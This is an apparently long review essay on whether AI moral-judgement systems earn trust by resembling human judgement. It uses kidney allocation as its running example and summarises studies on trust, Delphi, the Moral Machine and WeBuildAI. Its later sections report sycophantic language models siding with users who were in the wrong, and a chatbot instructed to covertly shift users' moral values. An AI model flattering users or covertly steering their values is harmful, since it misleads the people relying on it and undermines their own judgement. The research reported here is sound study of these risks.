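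Process similarity could in principle help. People project their own thinking onto other humans more than onto machines, which is probably why a single agreement with a human adviser counts for so much. With a machine, they would need evidence that it reasons as they do. If the physician knew that the system, like her, always checks for dependents first and then waiting time, she would have grounds to expect agreement in the next case, whatever she thought of machines in general.

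But each adviser in these studies did give a reason, citing an important ethical principle in the same words whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Participants still expected less of the AI in future, so one sentence of principle was evidently not enough. A fuller, truthful account of how the system decides might do better, especially if people could use it to predict verdicts themselves, but researchers have yet to compare such an account from a human with the same account from an AI.

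### The expectation that machines count lives

In their last study, Myers and Everett showed 377 people four unnamed advisers considering a dilemma in which a gunman has planted a bomb and will call off the explosion only if James kills a colleague. The advisers considered whether James should do it to save five people, whether a woman called Julie should do it, and whether James should do it to save a thousand.

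One adviser always recommended the killing and another always rejected it. A third recommended it only when a thousand lives were at stake, and a fourth changed its answer only when James was replaced by Julie, a morally irrelevant change. After learning that at least one adviser was an AI, 48.5% of participants picked the one that always recommended the killing as the most likely machine. Far fewer picked the fourth. People apparently expect a moral AI to be rigidly utilitarian more than they expect it to be unreliable.

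The expectation that machines are more utilitarian than people doesn't fit the language models that researchers have tested. The models in Garcia and colleagues' study were no more utilitarian than people, and the newer one was less so in the most personal dilemmas. Barabadi and colleagues also found that their two models' answers depended on the context. This supports showing people how a system reasons. If someone distrusts a system for allocating kidneys because they wrongly imagine that it only adds up years of life, a faithful explanation could correct the mistake.

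Participants placed the most trust in the adviser that always rejected the killing. They trusted it more than the one that made an exception to save a thousand lives, although they agreed with the two about equally. This could be a problem for a model of human moral judgement. Many of the people in the kidney interviews gave a feature more or less weight depending on the rest of the case, and an accurate model of them would do the same. People might put more trust in a model that applies a simple rule without exceptions, even if they don't follow such a rule themselves.

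### Whether machines should follow human norms

People may not want a machine to give the kind of moral advice a person might give. In a 2015 study that started much of this research, Bertram Malle and colleagues described a runaway mine train with four miners aboard. Diverting the train onto a side rail would save them but kill one other miner. People expected a robot to divert the train more than they expected a human to, and they blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so.

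Later work has made this difference look smaller. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) reports that thirteen studies by Malle and colleagues found that people hold humans and robots to similar norms in dilemmas like this one. However, people still blamed a human less than a robot for doing nothing.

Chen and Xie tested the same dilemma on 1,002 US adults in August 2025 and added the machine's designers. Each participant judged one of four versions.

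| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
|---|---|---|
| A human repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| An advanced repair robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| The same robot, with a mention that the company's engineers programmed it | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| The engineers, for programming the robot to divert the train | 62.9% | 65.3% |

The first two rows show no significant difference between the human and the robot. A smaller share of people thought the train should be diverted when the story mentioned the engineers. The share was 10 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the plain one, and 13 points lower for the engineers. The differences from the repairman were smaller, and the evidence for them was weaker.

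This seems odd, since every robot has a programmer and the participants surely knew that. Chen and Xie offer two explanations. People may accept a terrible choice in an emergency but object when someone turns it into a policy for all future emergencies. Or they may object to letting a machine make such a decision at all, and the mention of engineers reminds them that somebody chose to let it. Participants' comments give some support to the second explanation. A language model sorted the comments by theme and found objections to robots as moral decision-makers in 7.6% of comments about the plain robot and 12.4% of comments about the programmed one.

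The first explanation may matter less for kidneys, because a national body already sets a standing allocation policy and nobody expects a doctor to improvise. The second still applies in full, because a hospital that explains honestly how its system works will have to say that developers built it to copy certain people's judgements. If a reminder of human design makes people stricter, the hospital could lose some approval by being honest, even from people who would have made the same choice as the system.

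### When people judge humans and machines differently

In the mine train dilemma, most people favour the same action whether a human or a robot takes it, so it may hide differences that appear elsewhere. Chen and Xie describe research by Chu and Liu on dilemmas in which saving several people requires using one person as a means. In those dilemmas, more people thought that a robot should sacrifice the one person than thought that a human should.

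A study by Kneer and Viehoff, cited in the same paper, is closer to the kidney decision. When something scarce had to be distributed, people were more likely to say that an AI should choose fairness over the greatest total benefit than to say that a human should. If people wanted machines to be utilitarian, we would expect the opposite. Someone might accept a doctor who gives the kidney to the patient with the most years to gain, but want a machine to treat everyone on the list alike.

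Rescue cases also suggest that people don't simply prefer utilitarian machines. In eight experiments with 3,752 participants, *Innocence over utilitarianism* compared how people judged robots and humans who had to choose whom to save after an accident. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people who had caused the accident. These participants cared about who deserved help as well as how many people the robot could save.

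Sometimes people agree about what a human and a machine should do but assign blame differently. *AI in the Sky* compares people's judgements of a human drone pilot and an artificial agent facing the same military dilemma. More than 80% of those people thought that the decision-maker, whether human or machine, should launch a missile. But they blamed the two differently, apparently because people less readily see a machine as part of a social structure that can justify its actions. A pilot has superiors who share the responsibility. A physician who follows her hospital's policy has a similar defence, but people may not extend it to a kidney system that follows the same policy.

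Not all studies find such differences. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports that people blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed it, and that whether the offender was a human or an autonomous machine made no difference. The standards people apply to machines therefore seem to vary with the situation, so a developer couldn't safely assume either that they match the standards for humans or that they differ in a fixed direction.

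These results raise the possibility that moral judgement models are trained on people's answers to the wrong question. Researchers who ask people which patient they would choose learn how people think a human should decide. If the same people think a machine should decide differently, the model could copy their answers perfectly and still do what they don't want.

The size of the problem is hard to estimate from Chen and Xie's study, because no participant judged both a human and a machine. The percentages imply that at least some people would answer the two questions differently, but not how many. In the mine case, the difference would not change the majority verdict, since about two-thirds or more wanted the train diverted in every version. It would matter more in closely divided cases, such as the choice between patients A and B, where a shift of ten percentage points could easily turn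 a majority into a minority.

### Modelling what people want of a machine

Developers can respond simply by asking people what a machine should do. Suppose the physician, choosing for herself, gives the kidney to patient A because of the three dependents. When a researcher asks which patient the hospital's AI should choose, she picks patient B, who has waited seven years, because she thinks a machine should go by waiting time and leave family circumstances to people. A developer could use the same mathematics to fit one model to her own choices and another to her answers about the AI. Both models would describe her moral judgement, but on different questions. The kidney interviewees who hoped an AI would avoid their own biases made a similar distinction.

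Chen and Xie distinguish three possible targets for an AI system: how a human should act, how an AI should act in the same situation, and how a designer should program the AI to act. They point out that choosing between these targets is a moral decision. The reply therefore still leaves developers to choose a target, but it lets them find out how much the choice matters. If people favour patient B whether they are asked about the physician, the AI or its designers, the choice of target doesn't change the result.

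A developer who takes this route has to ask what people want from a machine rather than what they expect from it. In Myers and Everett's studies, people expected an AI to be utilitarian but trusted utilitarian advisers less, so a system built to match their expectations would have been trusted less.

People may also have less settled views about how machines should behave than about how other people should. Most have never had to decide how a machine should allocate kidneys, and a passing mention of engineers moved Chen and Xie's results by about ten points. A model fitted to such answers might partly reflect the wording of the survey. The answers could also change as people get used to AI, so developers would have to keep surveying people.

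The reply also changes the original argument, whose supporters wanted an AI that people would trust because it thinks as they do. The second model doesn't think as the physician does when she makes the choice herself. If she trusts it, that will be because it meets her standards for a machine, which is closer to what Jacovi and colleagues call intrinsic trust. A truthful explanation would also have to be that the system ignores dependents because she said a machine should, rather than that it weighs them as she does.

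Some people think no machine should choose between patients, and a system that modelled their view correctly would have to hand the decision back to a person.

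## From one user's trust to public trust

Developers can adjust an AI to one medic's priorities and readjust it for the next, but a policy for allocating kidneys has to be the same for everyone on the waiting list. If people's trust depends on how similar the AI's moral judgements are to their own, and people disagree about which factors should count, the same system could gain one group's trust and lose another's.

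### An average that matches nobody

Suppose Ruth allocates kidneys only by how long patients have waited, Omar only by how many people depend on them, and Lena only by how many years of life they would gain. The table scores four imaginary patients from 0 to 10 on each consideration.

| Patient | Waiting time (Ruth) | Dependents (Omar) | Years gained (Lena) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
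| 2 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

A perfect copy of Ruth would give the kidney to patient 1, who is Omar's last choice. A copy of Omar would choose patient 2, who is Lena's last choice, and a copy of Lena would choose patient 3, who is Ruth's last choice.

A developer might therefore average the three people's judgements, which means giving each consideration equal weight. The averaged model chooses patient 4, who is nobody's first choice. It also weighs waiting time against dependents and years of life, which none of the three does. So it has neither decision similarity nor process similarity with any of them. Ruth, Omar and Lena could each read a faithful explanation of its choice and truthfully say that they don't think that way.

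Patient 4 may still be the right choice. All three people rank this patient second, so nobody has much to complain about. But that supports the choice as a fair compromise, which Ruth could accept without believing that the system thinks as she does.

Averaging can also overrule a majority. Suppose one patient scores 6, 6 and 0 on the three considerations and another scores 5, 5 and 9. Ruth and Omar slightly prefer the first patient, while Lena strongly prefers the second. The averaged model ranks the second patient higher, by about 6.3 points to 4, whereas a simple vote would favor the first by two to one. Someone has to decide whether strong preferences should count for more than mild ones, because data about the three people can't settle that question.

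### Trust that depends on whose side the AI takes

Real disagreements often follow political lines, and so can people's trust in an AI. Liu and Moore (2025), in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*, tested this in three studies with a total of 804 people. Participants read about an AI that looked for unusual patterns in the decisions of judges and bank staff. In one story, it found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage requests from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge ruled against companies in pollution cases more often than average. The researchers expected the first finding to suit liberal intuitions and the second conservative ones.

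In all three studies, participants were more willing to act against the accused person when the AI's finding suited their politics, even though the AI did the same kind of statistical work in every story. The results for trust were less consistent. In the table, an effect of 0.20 means that a move of one standard deviation across the political scale changed the difference in trust between the two kinds of story by a fifth of a standard deviation. For the third study, the scale is participants' support for the particular cause.

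| Study | Participants | Effect of political fit on trust | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 201 | 0.13 | −0.03 to 0.28 |
| Second | 301 | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.38 |
| Third, LGBTQ+ stories | 302 | 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Third, environmental stories | the same 302 | 0.04 | −0.07 to 0.14 |

All four estimates are positive but small, and only the second is clearly above zero. In the third study, people's general optimism about AI predicted their trust better. The samples also leaned left, with at most about a fifth of participants on the conservative side of the scale. Liu and Moore had predicted that conservatives would respond more strongly to political fit, but in the first two studies liberals did.

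These responses aren't necessarily biased. Someone with good reason to think that banks mistreat same-sex couples also has some reason to believe an AI that reports a case of it. But the studies show that people can trust an AI more or less depending on whom it accuses, even when its method stays the same.

Newer experiments with chatbots found a clearer effect. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (Eder, Lechner and Jakesch, 2025), 1,000 people in the United Kingdom spent three to five minutes discussing a controversial topic, such as higher taxes on the rich or the use of animals in research, with an assistant based on GPT-5. The researchers randomly assigned the assistant to argue for or against the proposal. The more a participant already favoured the assistant's side, the more they trusted it, with correlations of .29 when it argued for the proposal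 and .24 when it argued against. Both are slightly larger than the correlation between alignment and trust among the military medics.

People were about equally satisfied with the assistant whichever side it took, rating it on average 3.43 out of 5 when it argued for the proposal and 3.54 when it argued against. But supporters and opponents preferred different assistants, which can't be seen from these averages. A hospital that reported only the public's average opinion of its kidney system could miss the same kind of split.

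Participants also thought the assistant that agreed with them was more persuasive, yet they changed their opinions more after talking to one that disagreed. Part of this could be a statistical effect, because people who give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Still, people's sense of being persuaded was a poor guide to whether they had changed their minds.

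The preprint *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports a similar split in trust across five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany. Conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more, and liberals trusted liberal ones more. Making a chatbot seem ideologically similar to the user also raised trust directly.

This could make disagreements harder to resolve, because people may think an AI is neutral when it only shares their views. Messer (2025), in *How do people react to political bias in generative Artificial Intelligence?*, found that people saw AI as more objective when its political bias matched their own views, and were more willing to let it be used for decisions such as loan approvals. If Ruth thinks a system that goes by waiting time is objective, she will probably see Omar's objection as a request for special treatment.

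A chatbot company can avoid the conflict by giving each user an assistant that agrees with them, though this may create echo chambers. It could also offer a chatbot that presents several viewpoints. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports research suggesting that balanced news chatbots can earn trust from people with a range of ideological backgrounds. A kidney allocation system can also describe several viewpoints, but it has to give the kidney to one patient.

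Most of these experiments concern partisan politics, where people already take sides. Views on kidney allocation may be less tied to identity, in which case similarity would divide the public less. That could change if a politician or newspaper began to describe the system as the other side's. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found in an American experiment that warning people about a chatbot's political bias made it less persuasive.

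### The Moral Machine

Two well-known projects tried to model the moral judgements of large numbers of people. The first was the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But countries fell into three broad groups, and the preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the group that included many Asian countries. A worldwide average would therefore misrepresent whole regions as well as individuals.

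In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) used the website's data to fit a model to each of about 1.3 million people, then combined the models into one that could choose between outcomes on their behalf.

Critics objected to using such results to program cars. The visitors were volunteers, and young men were over-represented. Real cars have no data on who will die, let alone on the victims' ages and occupations. The website also made people choose between particular kinds of victim. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray later offered people the option of treating everyone equally, most wanted that.

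A popular preference can also be a bad basis for policy. In 2017, a German government ethics commission said cars must not choose between victims by personal features such as age, which rules out one of the strongest preferences in the data. Awad and colleagues discussed this conflict and thought policymakers should know what the public wants, but they didn't propose that policymakers simply obey it.

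Two of the researchers behind the voting system later worked on a project with a real charity, partly because of such problems. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out in *WeBuildAI* that it is hard to turn answers to hypothetical dilemmas into working technology. Researchers have since used the Moral Machine data mainly to study human preferences and to compare language models with people.

### Delphi

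The second project was Delphi, a language model that the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released in October 2021. Users could type in an action, such as ignoring a phone call from a friend, and get a judgement on whether it was acceptable. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained it on 1.7 million moral judgements (*Delphi*, 2021). In their tests, human raters accepted about 92% of its answers.

The public quickly found answers from Delphi stating that genocide was acceptable if it made everybody happy, and that being a white man was more morally acceptable than being a black woman. These answers spread widely online, and the researchers revised the system and added warnings that it was an experiment. Other researchers, including Talat and colleagues, objected that Delphi presented its annotators' averaged opinions as moral verdicts.

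Delphi's 92% accuracy was never likely to secure public trust. That figure measures how often Delphi gave an acceptable answer to the test questions, most of which were probably not very divisive. People who read about Delphi in the news saw a handful of its worst answers, and a single answer excusing genocide is a good reason not to ask it for moral advice again. High average similarity to human judgement does little to prevent this loss of trust, because people see only individual answers.

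In a later paper, *Investigating Machine Moral Judgement through the Delphi Experiment* (2025), Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi more modestly, as a system trained to predict the moral judgements of people in the United States. They acknowledge its limited awareness of other cultures and its pervasive biases. Some of the team also helped to build a successor that handles disagreement differently, by listing the values, rights and duties that bear on a situation, including ones that conflict (*Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Such a system could show Ruth, Omar and Lena why they disagree, but they would still need a way to choose a patient.

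### Letting people's models vote

WeBuildAI offers one way to choose, by giving each person's model a vote. Lee and colleagues worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as food pantries. Staff had been choosing recipients by hand, often for convenience, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would share the food more fairly without making its volunteers drive too far.

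The participants were staff, volunteers, donors and people from the organisations that received food. Each chose one recipient from each of 40 to 50 pairs, which differed in features such as local poverty, travel time and the date of the last donation. A computer fitted a weighted sum to each participant's choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rules. Fifteen later compared their rules with the fitted model, and ten of them said the fitted model represented them better.

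One participant, R2, picked his own rules over the fitted model as the better representation of him, even though the rules predicted only 76% of his later choices and the model predicted 90%. He thought that policy should come from principles, and he didn't trust his case-by-case answers.

For each donation, the 23 final models rank all the possible recipients, and a voting method called the Borda count combines the rankings. With four options, a voter's first choice gets three points, the second gets two, the third gets one and the last gets none. If Ruth, Omar and Lena voted this way, patient 4 would win with six points, and the other patients would get four each. The averaged model picks the same patient, but with voting each person can see their own reasoning in one of the votes.

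Participants thought that the weight of the models' votes should depend on people's roles, and on average they gave 46% of the voting power to the charity's staff, 24% to the recipients, 19% to the volunteers and 11% to the donors. The system then showed a member of staff its top twelve recommendations and how each group had ranked each option, and the staff member made the final decision.

Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on records of 1,760 past donations. Human staff had given about 5% of the donations to the half of the organisations that received least, while the algorithm would have given that half about 20%. The typical journey would also have been shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. These were simulations, so they couldn't show how staff would use the recommendations or whether volunteers would accept the trips.

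### Whether similarity or having a say raised trust

Participants in the WeBuildAI project said the process increased their trust in the algorithm and the charity and made both seem fairer. Their reasons suggest that similarity and having a say both mattered.

Similarity seems to have helped V1, a volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could be useful for such complex decisions. After seeing how the two models worked and how well they predicted the answers, V1 "wholeheartedly" trusted the algorithm. Eight participants were also reassured to find that other people's models shared their basic principles, such as giving priority to poorer areas.

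But similarity can't easily explain why people trusted the combined system. Its top twelve recommendations often left out every group's first choice, much as patient 4 was nobody's first choice. Three participants were pleased that other people's models differed from theirs. R1, who ran a programme at a recipient organisation, thought the result would be fair only "if you took the average of everybody", because one person's experience was subjective.

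The clearest case is V6, another volunteer, who cared most about poverty, income and access to food. Her trust in the charity fell when she discovered that its staff gave these less weight than she did. She still trusted the algorithm, which she considered fair because people had created it collectively, though she was glad that a human would check its decisions.

Having a say therefore probably did more than similarity to build trust in the final algorithm. But similarity mattered at an earlier stage, because people hardly have a say if the model that votes on their behalf misrepresents them. All but one of the participants who chose between two models mainly wanted the one that best represented their beliefs.

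The project had no comparison group, so other explanations are possible. Participants spent hours with friendly researchers, who paid them $10 an hour and later asked them what they thought of the result. D2, who managed dining services at a school, called the algorithm fair because he had come to know and trust the people building it. A kidney system for a whole country could not rely on people knowing its builders personally.

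*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gives some support to the idea that control matters. In this laboratory study, groups used an algorithm to divide goods among themselves. Letting them adjust the result made it seem fairer, while explaining the result had mixed effects. Patients on a kidney waiting list can't have this much control, because they can't meet to renegotiate who gets the organ.

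To separate the effect of having a say from the effect of liking the outcome, researchers could fit a model to every participant and randomly choose which models get a vote. Within each group, some people would see a final policy close to their own views and others would see one far from them. If, among people who disliked the policy, those whose models voted trusted it more than those whose models didn't, having a say would have increased trust by itself.

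It is also unclear how far such trust would spread beyond the participants. The people who ate the food had no models, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about its deliveries. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them instead. Nearly all the participants were white, and most of those who reported their education had degrees. In a national kidney system, almost everyone would, like the people who ate the food, have to trust a process in which others took part.

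*The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results can cause participation fatigue. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) describes systems meant to give contributors some lasting power. Each system is built from many people's separate models, so a contributor who objects to how it is used can withdraw their model. However, the researchers ran their test systems centrally and say they have provided only a technical basis for collective governance.

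### Trust in rules and auditors

Most people will never build a model of their own moral judgement or examine anyone else's. Knowles and Richards (2021) argue in *The Sanction of Authority* that researchers have therefore been studying the wrong relationship. The usual theories describe a person who judges whether an AI deserves trust and then decides whether to use it. Members of the public rarely do either, because they are subject to AI without using it. A kidney patient may not know that software ranked the waiting list, can't assess the software and has no other list to join.

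Knowles and Richards compare this with the way people trust other complicated systems. Hospital patients rely on a system that sets standards for doctors and punishes those who break them, so they don't investigate each doctor's training. A white coat is enough for them to recognise who belongs to that system. On this view, people distrust AI because they can see that no comparable system governs it, not because they can't follow its calculations.

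According to Knowles and Richards's theory, to win trust such a system needs recognisable signs of trustworthiness, norms that people can see it enforcing, and officials with the power to enforce them. For AI, they propose that developers document their systems in a standard form and that independent experts audit them. Regulators should also announce when they have found a harmful system and stopped its use, because otherwise the public has no way of knowing that the rules work.

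Knowles and Richards even think that explaining an AI's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it may suggest that people are supposed to check the system themselves. Similarly, an airline would reassure few passengers by giving them the maintenance records and asking them to look for faults. If Knowles and Richards are right, showing everyone how the kidney system reasons could reduce trust in it, even if the explanation were faithful and the reasoning familiar. They still want experts to be able to explain such a system and members of the public to be able to challenge it in court.

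The strongest argument for this view is that it doesn't require people to agree about morality. Although Ruth, Omar and Lena can't all have a system that reasons as they do, they can all have a published rule, an auditor who checks that the hospital follows it, and a way to appeal. These safeguards also work for people who deal with dozens of AI systems a day and have no time to compare any of them with their own thinking. Organ allocation already works in a similar way, since patients don't ask whether the members of the national allocation body think as they do.

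The argument is theoretical, though, and Knowles and Richards did not test whether audits or visible penalties raise trust. Someone who distrusts the government may also distrust its auditors. An audit checks only whether the kidney system follows the policy, so Omar could trust the audit completely and still think the policy is wrong.

### What similarity can add

Knowles and Richards suggest that similarity can still matter here, because they expect the public to ask, among other questions, whether AI's rules reflect "my own values". People who never examine a kidney system can still care whether those who wrote its policy considered what matters to them.

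Models of moral judgement could help policymakers see which groups a draft policy would disappoint, and in which cases. At the food charity, staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short journeys. The volunteers' models showed a wider range of views, and one member of staff began to wonder whether she had been hearing mainly from the people who complained. A body that allocates kidneys could test a draft policy in a similar way, using models of patients, donors and doctors.

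Such models could also reveal rules that hardly anyone accepts. People may never agree on how to weigh dependents against waiting time, but most of the kidney interviewees ignored patients' working hours. If a proposed system gave working hours a lot of weight, it would conflict with nearly everyone's judgement, and policymakers would have to justify that weight or remove it.

Finally, the body could publish the disagreement along with the decision. It could tell Ruth that patient 4 got the kidney, and that the models of her view, Omar's and Lena's had each ranked this patient second. She would learn that the system's ranking differed from hers, and that its designers had taken her view into account.

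## Whether trust gained through similarity is deserved

A kidney system could win people's trust by resembling them and still not deserve it. If the physician trusts the system because it reasons as she does, her trust is warranted only under these conditions:

1. The likeness is real, and the system doesn't just appear to reason as she does.
2. The likeness extends to new cases, including ones unlike any that she or the developer has checked.
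3. The judgement that the system copies is sound.

She can't easily tell when one of these fails, because the system may still agree with her. Experiments also suggest that people trust a system more when it agrees with them and when it seems intelligent, but neither guarantees any of the three.

### How the likeness can fail

The first condition fails when a system's explanations don't describe how it decides, as sometimes happens with language models. It also fails when a chatbot agrees with everybody. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had voted that every writer was in the wrong, but on average the models told 51% of the writers that they weren't. If both sides of a quarrel consulted such a chatbot,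 each might conclude that it shared their judgement. Newer models may flatter people less.

A real similarity to human judgement can also be limited to some kinds of cases. The physician might check the system on a hundred ordinary pairs of patients, then meet a patient whose first transplant failed because he stopped taking his medicine. If the system has no way to represent that fact, its record on the ordinary pairs is weak evidence of how well it will judge this patient's case. In the position paper, Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that models which capture human reasoning in one area often fail in another.

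Language models can change their moral verdicts even when the facts stay the same. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that the verdicts of four models mostly stayed the same after superficial changes to a story but were highly sensitive to its point of view. A hospital using such a model might therefore get one verdict from a patient's letter and another from a doctor's summary of it.

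### Agreement on a shared mistake

The third condition is the hardest to check, because a system that shares the physician's bias gives her no reason to notice it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she chooses which patient gets a kidney in each of 100 pairs. On reflection, she believes that an old criminal conviction shouldn't affect anyone's chance. Twenty of the pairs include one patient with a conviction, and by her considered standards that patient should get the kidney every time. When she is busy, though, she passes over that patient in 15 of the 20. In the other 80 pairs, she always chooses as she would on reflection.

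The hospital tries two versions of the system, and each makes four mistakes on the 80 ordinary pairs. The first version ignores convictions. The developer trains the second on the physician's recent choices, and it learns to pass over anyone with a conviction.

| Who decides | Agrees with the physician's choices, out of 100 | Right by her considered standards, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Physician alone | – | 85 |
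| First version | 81 | 96 |
| Second version | 91 | 76 |

The second version agrees with her more often but makes worse decisions by her own standards. It does worse than she does alone because it always follows a habit she sometimes resists. If she judged the two versions by how often they matched her, she would pick the worse one, and so would a developer who graded them on how well they predicted her choices.

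If a truthful explanation showed her that the second version passes over everyone with a conviction, she might be appalled and then recognise the habit as her own. Keswani and colleagues want to show people such conflicts and suggest letting them mark reasoning that the AI should avoid. This works only for biases that people reject once they see them. A physician who thinks that people with convictions deserve less would find the explanation reassuring. The system would meet her standards, but the patients would have no reason to trust it.

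Agreement can have a similar effect in conversation. Cheng and colleagues had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each person a chatbot instructed to treat that person's actions as either justified or unjustified. People whose chatbot agreed with them were afterwards more convinced that they had been right than those whose chatbot disagreed, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the chatbot's moral trustworthiness 9% higher. Some called it "objective" and "fair", and such remarks were about equally common in both groups.

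Because the comparison chatbot always disapproved, the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The researchers also couldn't know who had been at fault. But they found the same pattern among 804 people who read about disputes and imagined themselves as the person Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong.

### The judgement people would reach with time and information

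Keswani and colleagues propose that AI copy the reasoning people would use with enough time and information. This works well in the conviction example, because the physician already rejects her habit when she reflects. In other cases, nobody has a record of what she would decide, so the developer has to infer it.

One difficulty is choosing what information to give the physician. She could spend a day with patients who have been on dialysis for seven years, or with the children of someone who needs a kidney. Both would teach her something true and relevant, but the first might lead her to give more weight to waiting time, and the second to dependents. Giving her more time doesn't settle which experiences she should have, or in what order.

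She may also have no settled answer. Keswani and colleagues recognise that people may need experience to work out how they want to decide, and suggest interactive tools that let them see a model's consequences and correct it. But using such a tool may change what people think, as may showing them the conflicts in their reasoning.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) shows how easily a chatbot might change people's moral judgements. Its 53 participants rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot instructed to shift their judgements and four with a control chatbot. Their judgements moved in the intended direction only after conversations with the first chatbot, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants found both chatbots equally convincing and didn't realise that one was trying to persuade them. The study was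 small, and an honest tool, unlike this chatbot, would not be deliberately persuasive.

Developers could avoid influencing people in this way by collecting their considered judgements before anyone sees the AI. They might give physicians the medical facts, the best arguments on each side and several days to answer, then ask the same questions again a month later. The system could copy the verdicts that stay the same. Verdicts on some hard cases seem likely to change, given how unstable people's answers are, and the system should probably hand those cases back to the physician.

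### Trust and reliance on poor grounds

These problems would matter less if people could tell good moral advice from bad, but early evidence was discouraging. In December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the chatbot several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They then showed each participant one of its answers and asked them to judge a case of either diverting a runaway trolley or pushing a stranger off a bridge to stop it.

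The advice moved people's judgements in both cases, and telling them that it came from a chatbot made almost no difference. Eighty percent said they would have reached the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements they said they would have made still leaned towards the advice they had read. If they had been right, those judgements should have been similar whichever advice they read.

That version of ChatGPT has since been replaced. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could notice the inconsistency. The researchers also analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly recalled both the advice and its source. People who paid less attention may have been less affected.

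Newer studies have had similar results, though. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 30% of participants reversed their judgement of a dilemma after ChatGPT argued against it. People's general trust in AI didn't predict who would change their mind. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three studies in which language models were as persuasive as human advisers on everyday dilemmas, even though participants rated the humans as more trustworthy. In one study, the model's influence didn't depend on its past performance or on how trustworthy people thought it was. In another, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive.

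People can reasonably change their minds after hearing a good argument, so a reversal alone isn't evidence of misplaced reliance. The finding about reasons is more worrying, because people who were weighing the arguments should have responded more to good ones than to none. These results, like the military cadets' choices, suggest that trust ratings are a poor guide to how much people are influenced.

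*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation of drone warfare in which people relied on a robot's advice without good reason. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as containing enemies or civilians, then had to remember how one had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

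| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's input | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed and people kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, although the robot's answers were random and its agreement carried no information. The age of the technology hardly matters, since any system could give random answers. But the task mostly tested memory. Participants were unsure what they had seen, and nobody told them whether earlier answers had been right, so relying on a machine said to process images was not foolish. People may hold a moral conviction more firmly than the memory of a picture.

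People also infer an AI's morals from its intelligence. Myers and Everett's *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* reports nine studies, with 3,895 participants, that described humans and AI systems with different levels of intelligence or morality. Even when some of the studies defined intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are, participants expected a more intelligent AI to care more about avoiding harm, helping others and being fair. In one study, participants read that an AI called OmegaAI, or a man called Tom, had suddenly become far more intelligent. Trust in OmegaAI rose sharply, while trust in Tom barely changed.

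Many AI safety researchers reject the inference from intelligence to morality because they think an agent can combine high intelligence with almost any goals, a view they call the orthogonality thesis. Myers and Everett note that more capable models currently tend to match human moral judgements better, but they credit this largely to developers' deliberate safety training. People who make the inference may therefore often be right at present, but they would be wrong about an intelligent system whose developer had skipped that training.

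The participants had only a short description to judge from, and they didn't consistently think a more intelligent AI would be less dangerous. Even so, a hospital might raise trust in its kidney system's moral choices by advertising how accurately the system forecasts survival, even though that accuracy doesn't show how it takes patients' dependents into account.

### Whether people should defer on moral questions

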